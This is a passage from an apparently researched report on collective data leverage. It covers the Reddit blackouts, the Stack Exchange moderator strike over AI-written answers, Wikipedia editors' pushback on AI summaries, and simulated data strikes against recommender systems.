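Many observers expected the app closures to drive users away. Waltenberger and colleagues tested this by following people who used six of the apps, including Apollo and Reddit is Fun. Reddit's data does not show which app a person uses, so the researchers looked for people who had posted in the subreddits devoted to each app, and found 9,125. They collected these users' 5.4 million comments from across the site between January and November 2023 and compared the four months before June with the four months after July. They also counted users of the ten subreddits most popular with this group.

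| Daily average | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of the six apps | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by those users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Comments by those who had threatened to leave | 463 | 273 | −41% |
| Active users in ten popular subreddits | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% (not significant) |

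On June 30, the last day before the apps closed, 331 of these people made their final comment, compared with an average of about six a day over the previous six months. The share of daily users who left ranged from 13% at Infinity to 34% at Reddit is Fun. The number of comments fell by a smaller percentage than the number of users, so the people who left had probably been less active than those who stayed.

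The 22% figure may somewhat overstate the effect of the closures. Some people drift away from any site over six months, and the study had no comparison group of individual users who had never relied on these apps. The ten popular subreddits cannot serve as that group, because newcomers there could replace people who left. The study also does not cover people who read Reddit without commenting. The 45% figure for people who had threatened to leave comes from a small group, of whom only about 75 were active on a typical day beforehand. Still, it helps in estimating how much to discount public promises to quit, which is otherwise hard to judge in campaigns such as QuitGPT.

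Most people moved to Reddit's own app or website, where they could find the same conversations. Lemmy, a rival made up of independently run sites, grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to about 32,000, while Reddit had 73 million daily users. Leaving a subreddit is harder than switching chatbots because the other members need to come too. Li (2022), in *Democratizing Power in Tech*, also found that a lack of alternatives was a major reason people gave for not protesting, based on a 2019 survey of 398 American internet users about five large technology companies. About 30% were already protesting against at least one of the companies by changing or stopping their use of its products, and another 19% were interested in doing so.

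Reddit may even have made money from the closure of outside apps. Those apps had not shown Reddit's ads, so the company lost no ad revenue when their users quit and gained some when users moved to its own app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimated the gain at $16 million to $18 million a year. The protesters were asking Reddit to give up this gain, about three months of which would have covered the $4.4 million that a total two-day shutdown would have cost.

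### How Reddit reduced the moderators' leverage

Since 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's permission to make a public subreddit private, the step that made both blackouts possible. They also need permission to label a public subreddit "not safe for work", another tactic from 2023 that threatened ad sales. EMARKETER's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space* reports an exception for subreddits that have fewer than 5,000 members or are less than 30 days old. The exception poses little danger to Reddit, because communities of that size attract few readers and little advertising.

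The rule is a lasting consequence of the protests, and it left the moderators weaker than before. They can still stop working, but spam takes time to accumulate and the company can look for replacements in the meantime. *Why Reddit?*, a set of papers for the site's twentieth anniversary, includes a more optimistic argument that Reddit's unusual structure still allows forms of resistance that are not possible on more centralized platforms. Moderators still write their subreddits' rules and can contact one another, which would help them organize. But without the power to close their subreddits, they would need far more people to act for much longer.

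By early 2024, Reddit had also agreed to let AI developers train on its users' posts and comments, under licenses worth more than $200 million over about three years. One license was with Google, for roughly $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*.

Data licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Advertising brought in $847 million of that, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). That leaves at most $48 million, or about 5%, for licensing.

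Investors seem to expect much more from AI licensing. Reddit's shares fell 21% in the summer of 2026 after the company announced no new licensing agreements with its quarterly results, even though sales had risen 61%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). It was the shares' worst fall ever. This may give contributors a new way to apply pressure, since a protest that made data buyers doubt the future supply of good text could worry investors more than two days of lost advertising. Moderators couldn't use this pressure in 2023 because Reddit had not yet gone public.

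### Who controls the text

People who write on Reddit have little data leverage individually, because each supplies only a tiny fraction of the text. Moderators could withhold far more by closing thousands of subreddits, which hid years of conversation from the public web and from any crawler that arrived during the blackout. But Reddit still had the text and could sell it directly. To test how much losing such text altogether would worsen a model, researchers have removed data before training.

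Reddit itself has the most control, because it can sell or refuse access to everyone's posts at once. It has reportedly considered refusing. *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell sharply in July 2026 on news that it would not extend the agreement that let Google train on its content. The likely reason, according to Insider Monkey, is that Google uses Reddit's discussions to answer questions on its own pages, so people don't visit Reddit. Visits from search engines fell by an average of more than a million a week in October, and Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth in the fourth quarter if this continued.

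Reddit has good reason to worry more about losing visitors than about losing the license fee. At its third-quarter pace, it earns about $3.4 billion a year from advertising, so if Google's answers reduced that by 1.8%, the loss would cancel out the $60 million fee. Ending the agreement would resemble a data strike, except that the company would be withholding its users' writing for its own commercial purposes. It could use that leverage to ask for money or traffic without consulting those users.

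The moderators did not try to change how an AI model behaves in either blackout. In 2015 they wanted software and communication from Reddit. The dataset *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024) collects the posts that 5,351 subreddits on the organizers' lists had pinned to the top of their pages as the 2023 protest began. Its summary of the protesters' concerns covers the API's price, the survival of outside apps, the loss of moderators' tools and Reddit's push to make more money. The summary does not include a model's refusals, honesty or safety, or a right for writers to decide whether AI developers may use their work.

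The protesters' aims conflicted in one respect with control over AI training. They wanted cheap access to the API, and a low price for everyone would also have made it cheaper for AI developers to collect Reddit's text. The moderators were defending the same open access that had let AI developers take the text for free. Reddit could have avoided this conflict by charging apps and AI developers different rates, which would have satisfied the moderators and kept its licensing income.

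Moderators may influence models more through their ordinary work than they did through either protest. When they remove racist abuse or bad medical advice, they may slightly change what a model trained on Reddit learns. They do this to look after their communities, however, and developers can filter the text again or use further training to undo what the model learned from it. Volunteers at Stack Overflow, part of Stack Exchange, went on strike over AI itself in 2023, demanding the right to remove AI-generated posts.

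## Volunteers at Stack Exchange and Wikipedia bargaining over AI

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is by far the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. One company owns the network, but volunteers moderate it. Users who earn a good reputation can edit other people's posts and vote to close or delete them, and each site elects moderators to handle harder cases. In June 2023 many of these moderators stopped work because the company had told them to leave most AI-written answers alone.

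### A flood of plausible answers

People began pasting ChatGPT's answers into Stack Overflow within days of its release on November 30, 2022. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the volunteers could not cope because the answers were often wrong but usually looked right, and an expert had to read them carefully to tell. If one person posts 40 such answers in an evening and an expert needs ten minutes to check each, the checking takes almost seven hours, while a moderator can suspend the account in a minute.

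On December 5, the moderators who were around that weekend banned AI-generated posts and said they would act against anyone who posted them. They called the ban temporary because they did not think so few of them had the right to impose a permanent one. The ban received a net 5,249 upvotes, a record for the network's policy forum according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026).

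On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for suspected AI posts. The next day it published a different version, asking for a "very strict standard of evidence" before any suspension. The company thought that moderators' intuition was unreliable and that AI-text detectors made too many mistakes, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Moderators replied that they relied mainly on other signs. They could not tell the public how the two versions differed, because the company had barred them from sharing the private one.

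The strike began on June 5 with an open letter that 125 moderators, about 23% of those in the network, eventually signed. Hundreds of ordinary users added their names. At Stack Overflow, 15 of the 24 moderators took part, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023). The strikers stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling flags (users' reports of bad posts). They also switched off SmokeDetector, a spam-detection tool that volunteers had built. Some users stopped asking, answering and voting.

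The strike quickly affected moderation. Scholtz and colleagues found that fewer questions were closed during the strike, and one site in the network had more than 500 flags waiting. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a moderator said that smaller sites could manage for five days without moderation, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. The financial cost is hard to estimate because the strike damaged the sites' quality, and that damage could grow without the company losing any customers.

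Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages about the dispute, interviewed 14 people, and concluded that AI set off the strike but was not its main cause. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. One former moderator thought the same argument over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. In Hirschman's terms, moderators had lost their loyalty to the company, and voice had failed. Moderators also felt accused of driving newcomers away, but the study offers little evidence about newcomers because 13 of the 14 interviewees had spent at least five years on the network.

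The strikers soon also demanded that the company resume its data dumps. Every quarter it had put a free copy of all the public posts on the Internet Archive. In March 2023 its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, ordered a halt, according to the former employee who carried out the order and who writes as AMtwo. Contributors noticed in June that the new dump was missing. The company said it wanted to stop other organizations from profiting from the community's work. But contributors had written their answers on the understanding that anyone could have them, and volunteers used the dumps to make offline copies for prisoners and for people in places without internet access.

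### The settlement and what became of it

The strikers elected three negotiators, who met three of the company's staff on a private chat server that neither side fully controlled. They announced an agreement on August 2, after several weeks. Moderators then voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and the company's vice president for community promised "best efforts" to honor the agreement (*Timeline for Moderation strike*, 2023). The strike almost certainly caused these concessions, because the company negotiated them with the strikers and confirmed them in writing. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence that QuitGPT played a part in OpenAI's amended contract.

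Under the agreement, moderators could again remove a post as AI-written if it had one strong sign of AI writing or several weaker ones. Strong signs had to be ones that almost never occur in human writing. Moderators kept the list of signs private so people could not use it to avoid detection, and a company employee had to approve additions.

Stack Overflow's ban was still in force in July 2026 and was no longer temporary. It covers using AI to write or reword answers, though other sites in the network can set their own rules. When the company later tested AI-written answers, it did so only on sites whose moderators had agreed, and it hid each answer until an experienced user approved it, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The ban doesn't bind the company, which has since offered a feature called AI Assist. At least one user has asked how the company can reconcile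 this with banning AI-written answers as too unreliable to post.

Stack Exchange kept its promise about data dumps less fully. It had restored the dump in June 2023, and in the settlement it publicly committed to providing the dumps free of charge. In July 2024 it stopped uploading them to the Internet Archive. People would have to log in to the company's own site and agree not to use the file to train a large language model, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024). By then the company was selling the same text to Google and OpenAI. Contributors could still get a free copy, so the company kept its promise in a narrow sense, but they had wanted a public archive outside its control.

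Volunteers have continued to publish the dumps themselves. One of their copies, *Stack Exchange data dump* (2026), contains posts up to March 31, 2026. In the notes to an earlier copy, *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (Stack Exchange Community, 2025), they accused the company of adding watermarks or false data to the official files from June 2025, although the December files seemed clean. If they are right, the company used data poisoning, usually a protester's tactic, against people who copied its users' writing. Wu and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange could have left the dumps open and charged AI developers for faster access, much as Wikipedia's owner does.

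The company also agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network, and to stop issuing secret orders that affected users. For product changes, it promised only to seek feedback early and take it into account. It kept that promise reasonably well when it tested AI answers. In AMtwo's opinion, it did not keep it when it changed the dumps, since it had said it would ask people how they used the dumps and then surveyed them only about its API.

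Moderators had little power to punish a broken promise. The negotiators outlined a process in which at least 20% of moderators would have to vote, and 90% of those voting would have to find that the company had violated its formal Moderator Agreement. With 541 moderators, that meant about 97 votes against the company, more than three-quarters of the number who had signed the strike letter. The company would then have to apologize and undo the violation. But the process covered only that agreement, not the company's promise about data dumps, which was a separate public statement.

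### Defacing answers after the OpenAI deal

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that OpenAI would pay for access to its posts and use them to improve its models. The announcement on the network's forum received a net score of minus 1,065. Some contributors tried to take back their work. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that they found they could not simply delete it but could still edit it. One replaced popular answers with a protest message, and within an hour moderators had restored the text and suspended the account for seven days. Another filled a post with a long row of the letter h.

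Some suspensions were longer. yagmoth555, a moderator of Server Fault, another site in the network, reported that staff had advised 30 days for a first offense, without a warning, because repairing the posts took so much time. Volunteers were therefore undoing other volunteers' protest. Many had gone on strike a year earlier to protect the quality of the answers, and by that standard gibberish was as bad as text from ChatGPT.

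The company could restore the text because contributors had already given it permission. Contributors keep the copyright to their answers but publish them under a Creative Commons license, CC BY-SA, that they cannot revoke. The license lets anyone copy and adapt the work, even commercially, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. The site's terms also give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" right to use the text even after its author removes it. The site stores earlier versions of each post, so a moderator only has to restore one.

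It is less clear whether the company could sell the text for AI training without crediting contributors. Its terms allow it to "commercially exploit" what people post, which some contributors read as a second license with no duty to give credit. Others replied that the company had added this wording around 2018 and that earlier terms gave it only the rights it needed to run the service. The company said its AI partners had to credit contributors. Even if a court had ruled that contributors were owed credit, they would not have gained a right to withdraw their answers.

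Deletion also came too late to remove an answer from any copies of Stack Overflow's data already downloaded, let alone from a trained model. Anyone could have downloaded the data dumps, the latest from April, and some chatbots had already learned from everything ever posted on the site, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. The 2023 strikers had contributed to this by insisting on open dumps.

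yagmoth555 thought a formal request under European privacy law was a better form of protest than vandalism. Stack Overflow does offer to remove personal data, as a passage of its policy quoted by Dr_Jeff, in *You cannot delete your contributions, but it makes sense for this service*, confirms. Very little of a typical programming answer is personal data, though, so such a request might remove a name and leave the code.

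Chandrasekar said the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users. He had a reason to play down the protest, but even a much larger one would have done little damage. If 300 people had each ruined 100 answers and nobody had repaired them, the damage would have covered 30,000 of the site's 58 million posts, or about 0.05%.

### Wikipedia's AI summaries

Wikipedia's editors won a dispute over AI without going on strike. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, announced a two-week test of showing some mobile readers an AI-written summary at the top of articles, which it hoped would make difficult articles easier to understand. Editors objected almost unanimously. They thought readers would blame Wikipedia for the model's mistakes, and they didn't want a summary that editors couldn't correct placed above text that anyone could edit. They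 also complained that the Foundation had hardly consulted them.

The Foundation paused the test that month. It said it was still interested in such summaries but would not introduce them without editors' involvement. The timing and the Foundation's explanation make it very likely that the objections caused the pause. The objections had not yet harmed the Foundation, but it depends on unpaid editors for every article, and giving up a short experiment was an easy way to keep their goodwill.

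Editors then tightened their own rules. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete unreviewed AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion if they contained obvious signs, such as invented references. In March 2026 its editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. AI-written articles were a growing problem. According to research cited by Wu and colleagues, AI wrote about 5% of new English articles. The editors did not need the Foundation's consent for these rules, because they already decide what an article may contain.

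### Why 125 moderators won more than hundreds of contributors

About as many people went on strike in 2023 as defaced their answers in 2024, so the size of the protest can't explain why only the strikers won. One difference is that the company needed moderators to deal with new flags every day, whereas contributors had mostly finished their work. An answer written in 2014 was still useful to the company even if its author objected in 2024.

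The moderators were also hard to replace. Judging whether a fluent answer about database locking is wrong requires knowledge of databases, and the company had laid off 58 employees a month before the strike. Scarce skills had not been enough for Reddit's moderators, whose demand for cheaper access would have cost that company money. The Stack Exchange strikers mainly demanded to be allowed to keep doing unpaid work in the way they thought best.

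That demand suited the company's business better than its own policy did. The company was planning to sell the site's text to AI developers, and without moderation the site would fill with AI-written answers. Chandrasekar later told ABC News that Stack Overflow would be one of the few places left with "truly authentic, original human thought". Buyers have reason to want human writing, because a Rice University study cited by DevClass found that models trained repeatedly on AI output, without enough fresh human data, lose quality or variety.

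Organization also mattered. The strikers already had elections, a policy forum and private channels where moderators could plan, and they could choose three people to bargain for them. The company therefore knew whom to talk to and what would end the strike. The contributors who defaced their answers acted individually and had no representatives. Some wanted payment, some wanted credit and some wanted to keep their work from OpenAI, so no single concession could have satisfied them all. Wikipedia's editors had no negotiating team either, but they have long settled disputes by public discussion, and the Foundation could read the result.

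Leaving was a weaker threat. After the dispute over Monica, some contributors built Codidact, a nonprofit alternative, and more moved there after the strike. Codidact stayed small and short of volunteers, and one person involved told Wu and colleagues that communities "don't migrate" but "fragment".

The settlement held best where it conflicted least with the company's commercial interests. Letting moderators remove AI answers protected a product the company wanted to sell. Open data dumps gave that product away, and the company restricted them within a year of the agreement.

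In all these disputes, the volunteers bargained with the organization that ran the website and won changes to its rules. OpenAI was not a party to the strike and did not have to change anything about ChatGPT, including what it refuses to do or how honestly it describes its mistakes.

The contributors came closest to a demand about a model's behavior in wanting chatbots to credit them by name when using their answers. The company had promised that answers from Stack Overflow in ChatGPT would be "attributed", but 98% of the reactions about attribution that Scholtz and colleagues examined were negative. Many contributors thought a credit buried in the documentation for software developers was not enough. They would have needed leverage over OpenAI to get a more visible one, and OpenAI already had their answers.

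## Simulated data strikes against recommender systems

The Stack Overflow contributors who defaced their answers in 2024 never learned how much worse a model would be without those answers. To find out what a successful data strike would do, researchers have deleted some people's data from public datasets and trained models on the rest.

Much of this work concerns recommender systems, programs that choose which movies, products or posts to show each person. They are convenient to study because they learn from records that users create directly, such as ratings and clicks, and because small ones need so little computing power that researchers can retrain them hundreds of times.

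### A strike and a boycott on one scale

Vincent, Hecht and Sen made the first measurements in *Data Strikes* (2019), using ratings from MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. Their smaller dataset has 1 million one-to-five-star ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 movies. The larger has 20 million ratings from about 138,000 users.

Their recommender used singular value decomposition (SVD), which describes each user and each movie with a short list of numbers. If one number reflects how much a person likes horror and the matching number reflects how much horror a movie contains, multiplying the two helps predict that person's rating. The algorithm infers traits like these from the ratings alone.

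In the simulations, a striker deletes her account and keeps using the system as a guest. The system has no data about her, so it ranks movies by their average rating. A boycotter also deletes her data but stops using the system. Everyone else gets recommendations from a model trained without the deleted ratings.

Ordinary accuracy measures don't work for comparing these two protests, since a company could lose 80% of its customers and still serve the rest well. Vincent and his colleagues therefore devised a measure called surfaced hits, where a hit is a movie that a person rated four stars or more. They hid a fifth of the ratings at a time, had the recommender rank each person's hidden movies, and looked for hits at the top of the list, checking as many movies as that person had liked.

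Suppose Ana's hidden ratings cover seven movies, four of which she gave at least four stars. The recommender ranks all seven, and its top four include three that she liked, so she contributes three hits out of a possible four. Ben and Carla each liked three of their hidden movies. If Carla strikes, ranking her movies by average rating yields only one hit, and if she boycotts, she contributes none.

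| User | Movies liked | Hits with no protest | Hits if Carla strikes | Hits if Carla boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Surfaced hits | | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Ana and Ben might lose a hit too, because the model no longer learns from Carla's ratings. The example leaves out this effect, but the experiments included it.

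Vincent and his colleagues simulated protests by randomly chosen groups of users, in 16 sizes from 0.01% to 99% of all users, and repeated each one 250 times on the smaller dataset. With no protest, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a data strike of the same size cut it only to 76.7%.

Almost all of the boycott's effect comes from lost customers. If 30% of users left and recommendations for the rest stayed equally good, surfaced hits would fall from 77.4% to 54.2% (0.7 × 77.4%). The simulated result was only 0.3 percentage points lower, so withdrawing the data caused about 1% of the total drop.

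### How much personalization the strikers removed

Vincent and colleagues argued that the 0.7-point fall matters more than it seems. A system that gave everyone the same ranking, based on movies' average ratings, would find about 76% of hits, so personalization adds only 1.4 points on the smaller dataset. By that standard, the strike removed half of what the algorithm contributes. A slightly larger strike, by 37.5% of users, reduced the recommender's performance to that of a technique from 1999.

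The measure also makes personalization look less useful than it is. The recommender only has to rank movies that a person had already chosen to watch and rate, and MovieLens users rate most movies generously, so even a random order would score about 62%. A real streaming service has to pick a few titles out of thousands, and knowing the viewer's taste should help much more with that.

A 30% strike removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalization on the larger dataset, compared with 50.2% on the smaller one. Personalization added more hits on the larger dataset, 3.3 points, so the strike still reduced hits by more, about 1.2 points compared with 0.7. But non-strikers lost only 4.2% of their benefit on the larger dataset, compared with 25.4% on the smaller. To hurt non-strikers as much on the larger dataset, 77% of users would have had to strike.

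Most of the loss came from the strikers giving up their own recommendations. If 30% of users lose personalization completely, and they had benefited from it as much as other users, the total benefit falls by 30% even if other users' recommendations don't get worse. That would account for about three-fifths of the loss on the smaller dataset and four-fifths on the larger.

A strike harms non-strikers less in a large system because the remaining ratings contain much of the same information as the strikers' ratings. Suppose a recommender estimates how much fans of slow Westerns will like a new release by averaging their ratings, and individual fans typically differ from the average by one star. With ten fans, the estimate is typically off by about 0.32 stars (one divided by the square root of ten). If three of them strike, the error grows to 0.38. With 1,000 fans, the error is about 0.032 stars,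 and losing 300 of them raises it to 0.038. The error grows by about a fifth in both cases, but in the larger system that is only about 0.006 stars, which is too little for anyone to notice.

### Strikes by people with similar tastes

Even a movie service with millions of users may have few who like a particular kind of movie, and those few depend on one another's ratings. Vincent and colleagues tested this by simulating a strike by half of a group, such as half of all women, and comparing the effect on the other half with the effect on users outside the group.

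| Group, half of which strikes | Change in hits for the rest of the group | Change for other non-strikers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% | 1.11 |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% | 4.24 |
| Under 18 | −0.27% | −0.03% | 9.02 |
| Aged 56 and over | −0.18% | −0.03% | 6.97 |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% | 7.16 |
| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% | −2.26 |
| The 10% who rated most | −0.76% | −0.45% | 1.71 |

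When half of the women went on strike, hits fell by 0.38% for the other women, about four times as much as for the men. Personalization had raised hits by only about 1.8% overall, so these women lost roughly a fifth of the average benefit. A strike by half of the men hurt everybody, because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings.

The reason seems to be how distinctive a group's taste is. The more a group's choice of movies differed from the average, the higher its ratio tended to be (correlation 0.55). A few extreme groups, including teenagers and horror fans, probably account for much of that correlation, because the rank correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The theory also does not explain why artists who did not strike got slightly better recommendations when other artists struck.

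Organizers could use this to drive a particular audience to a competitor, but it would most hurt the people they most want to recruit. Women who want a company to end discrimination may not want to make its service worse mainly for other women, especially if some of those women have no good alternative.

Vincent and his colleagues simulated fairly simple strikes. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) have since studied how much coordination can add to a strike's effect. They considered people who ask a company to remove their data from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning, and asked how much damage the best possible choice of deletions could do.

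Researchers have proved that coordination can increase the damage from a data strike by at least half. Their proof uses a very simple model that memorizes the right answer for each kind of example it has seen and guesses on any other kind. Suppose the model learns from about 1,000 examples, split roughly evenly between two kinds, and protesters can delete 500. They harm the model only if they remove every example of one kind. It then guesses on half of all cases and gets a quarter of all cases wrong.

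Each kind has about a 50% chance of having 500 examples or fewer. Protesters who share information can count the examples and delete the rarer kind, so they succeed 75% of the time, failing only when both kinds have more than 500. Protesters who act separately have to guess which kind is rarer and succeed 50% of the time. Coordination raises the expected error from 12.5% to 18.75%.

Watching the model change after each deletion helped less. In one example, it gave protesters acting separately an advantage of about 6%. It gave a fully informed group no advantage when the company retrained from scratch, because the group could plan everything in advance.

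Cianfarani and Cohen also tested deletions on image classifiers and found that deleting data chosen by its estimated value to the model did clearly more damage than deleting data at random. But real strikers would rarely have access to the whole training set, as the coordinated protesters in the proof do. A company does have that access, and Vincent and colleagues warned that it could run the same simulations to find which users its algorithm depends on least and then ignore their interests.

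### Giving the data to a competitor

In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) tested whether conscious data contribution avoids the diminishing returns that weaken strikes. Contributors gave copies of their data to a small competitor, so they could either leave the originals with the large company or delete them.

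The experiments covered four tasks: predicting movie ratings, predicting which images people would save on Pinterest, sorting pictures into ten categories, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. Vincent and Hecht trained the small company's model on data from 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of users, using five random samples at each size.

The study measured how far the small company had caught up by dividing its improvement over a low-data baseline by the large company's improvement over the same baseline. For example, if the baseline is 50% accuracy and the large company reaches 100% while the small one reaches 70%, the small company has gained 20 points to the large company's 50, or 40% as much. If contributors also delete their data and the large company falls to 90%, the figure rises to 20 out of 40, or 50%.

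The table gives the smallest group tested that took the small company a given part of the way.

| Task | 50% of the way | 80% of the way | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 5% of users | 10% | 20% |
| Movie ratings | 5% of users | 20% | 40% |
| Pictures | 5% of data | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% of data | 20% | 40% |

With data from 20% of users, the competitor was at least 80% of the way to the large company's performance on every task. Its movie recommender was about as accurate as the best ones from 2008. Having users also delete their data from the large company added little, at most five percentage points when 30% of users took part. When half took part, it added only three points on Pinterest and nine on toxic comments.

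These percentages depend heavily on the baseline. For toxic comments, the baseline model was trained on 1% of the data and scored about 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, while a model trained on 20% scored 0.96. A small company with only that 1% could therefore have offered a decent filter before anyone contributed data.

New customers are also harder to serve than the main results imply. Vincent and Hecht first tested the small company's recommenders on people who had given it their data. When they tested on all users, performance rose only in proportion to the number of contributors, because the recommenders had no data on the other users' tastes. A competitor with data from 20% of a rival's users could make good recommendations to those people right away, but anyone else who switched would get generic suggestions until they had supplied their own data.

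Some assumptions favor the campaign. The small company can read the data it receives and afford to train a model on it, and contributors are a random sample of users. The researchers had no record of who made each picture or comment, so they moved random items rather than the work of particular people. Other choices work against the campaign. For example, the small company never adjusted its methods to suit a smaller dataset, as a competent engineer would.

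The tactic has a firmer legal basis than a strike. European law gives people a right to take their personal data to another company, and Google already lets users download theirs. A strike may depend on removing data from a trained model, and methods for that are not yet ready for large-scale use, according to Cianfarani and Cohen. Contributors lose some privacy, because a second company now holds their data.

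### Whether returns to data really diminish

The case against small strikes assumes that a large company hardly needs its last million users. Recent studies offer mixed evidence for this.

Abdou (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, trained ten recommenders on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 public datasets. The largest sample gave the best result in about three-quarters of cases. In the median case, accuracy was still rising at the largest sample sizes about as fast as it had on average over the whole range, so Abdou found no general point at which more data stopped helping.

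Abdou's curves overstate what non-strikers would lose, so they are less encouraging for strikers than they seem. The samples kept each user's share of the ratings the same, so in a sample half the size everybody had about half as much history. A strike would instead remove some people's histories and leave everyone else's complete. A recommender will probably serve you worse with 20 of your ratings than with 40, however many other users it has.

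The method of removing data can determine whether performance falls or rises. In *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems*, a 2025 study of the same question, algorithms trained on half the data reached about 64% of their full-data performance under one method and about 110% under another. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show why organizers can't predict a strike's effect from a general curve of accuracy against data.

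Evidence from inside a company fits the earlier simulations better. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modeled the viewing choices of 2 million American Netflix users and then re-estimated the model with fewer of them. As they added users, the model became much better at predicting how viewers respond to changes in recommendations, but the gains shrank. With 1% of the users, the model explained nearly 60% less of the variation than with all of them.

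Zielnicki and colleagues also built a version that described each title by tags from human reviewers and facts such as cast and genre, so it didn't have to learn what a title is like from viewing records. It performed better until the version that relied on viewing records had data from about 30% of the sample, or 600,000 people. This is a model of demand, not Netflix's own recommender, but the result suggests that the company could limit the damage from a very large strike by paying people to describe its catalog.

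### From worse recommendations to a concession

Accuracy matters to a company only if it affects what customers do. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, estimated that showing everyone the most popular titles would make people 12% less likely to watch anything on a given day. Returning to matrix factorization, the family of techniques that includes SVD and that Netflix used a decade earlier, would make them 4% less likely to. The researchers checked their model against an experiment in which Netflix changed the recommendations of millions of people. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

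These figures allow a rough estimate of how much engagement Netflix would lose in a 30% strike. If strikers were recommended only popular titles and watched 12% less often, total engagement would fall by 3.6%. If everyone else lost 4.2% of the benefit of personalization, as on the larger MovieLens dataset, engagement would fall by roughly another 0.35%. The total loss would be about 4%, as much as would result from undoing ten years of progress in recommendation.

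The 4% loss is serious. Netflix's own estimates put it on a par with an earlier advance that the company had valued at more than $1 billion, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). A boycott by 30% of subscribers would still cost far more. Quartz, reporting on the idea of a data strike, put that share at about 55 million people. If each paid $10 a month, their departure would cost Netflix $6.6 billion a year. On these figures, the boycott would cost several times as much as the strike, whereas the difference in surfaced hits suggests more than 30 times as much.

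Strikers keep paying for their subscriptions, however, so Netflix loses money only if worse recommendations eventually lead people to cancel. Vincent and colleagues called their results a lower bound because they had left out such indirect effects. That would be right if the company did nothing, as in the simulations, but a real company could improve its algorithm, buy data, offer discounts to people who share their history, or require an account.

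Netflix's routine updates suggest how quickly it could respond. Aridor and colleagues studied 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, some kept a frozen version of the recommender while the others got every update. The updated version made better use of the viewing data Netflix already had, raising viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days people watched by 0.21%. At that rate, Netflix would need three to four months to make up what non-strikers lost in the estimate above, and about three years to make up the whole 4%. It would have made those improvements anyway, so the strike would still set it back, but customers would not see the service getting worse for long.

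Recruitment is a bigger obstacle. Vincent and his colleagues considered a 30% strike realistic because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. But those people had chosen many different companies at different times, and a strike needs them all to choose the same company at once. Even with enormous publicity, QuitGPT's organizers claimed cancellations equal to only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's paying subscribers. If 0.2% of Netflix's subscribers went on strike, their own reduced viewing would lower engagement by about 0.02%, an amount Netflix's engineers gained roughly every week in 2025.

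Strikers don't need money for an alternative service, and Vincent and colleagues later suggested that strikes might spread without much central organization, as hashtag campaigns do. But the free-rider problem remains, and the researchers told Quartz that organizing millions of people would be difficult. The experiment found that a 30% strike removed half the benefit of personalization in a dataset of 6,040 people. Quartz overstated this by reporting that such a strike would halve the "predictive power" of Netflix's algorithm.

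In a 2022 dissertation, Vincent distinguished measuring the potential impact of people's data from finding ways to turn that impact into actual leverage. The simulations measure potential impact. Organizers can also use them to see when a campaign would not be worth the effort, which is usually the case for a small strike against a large recommender.

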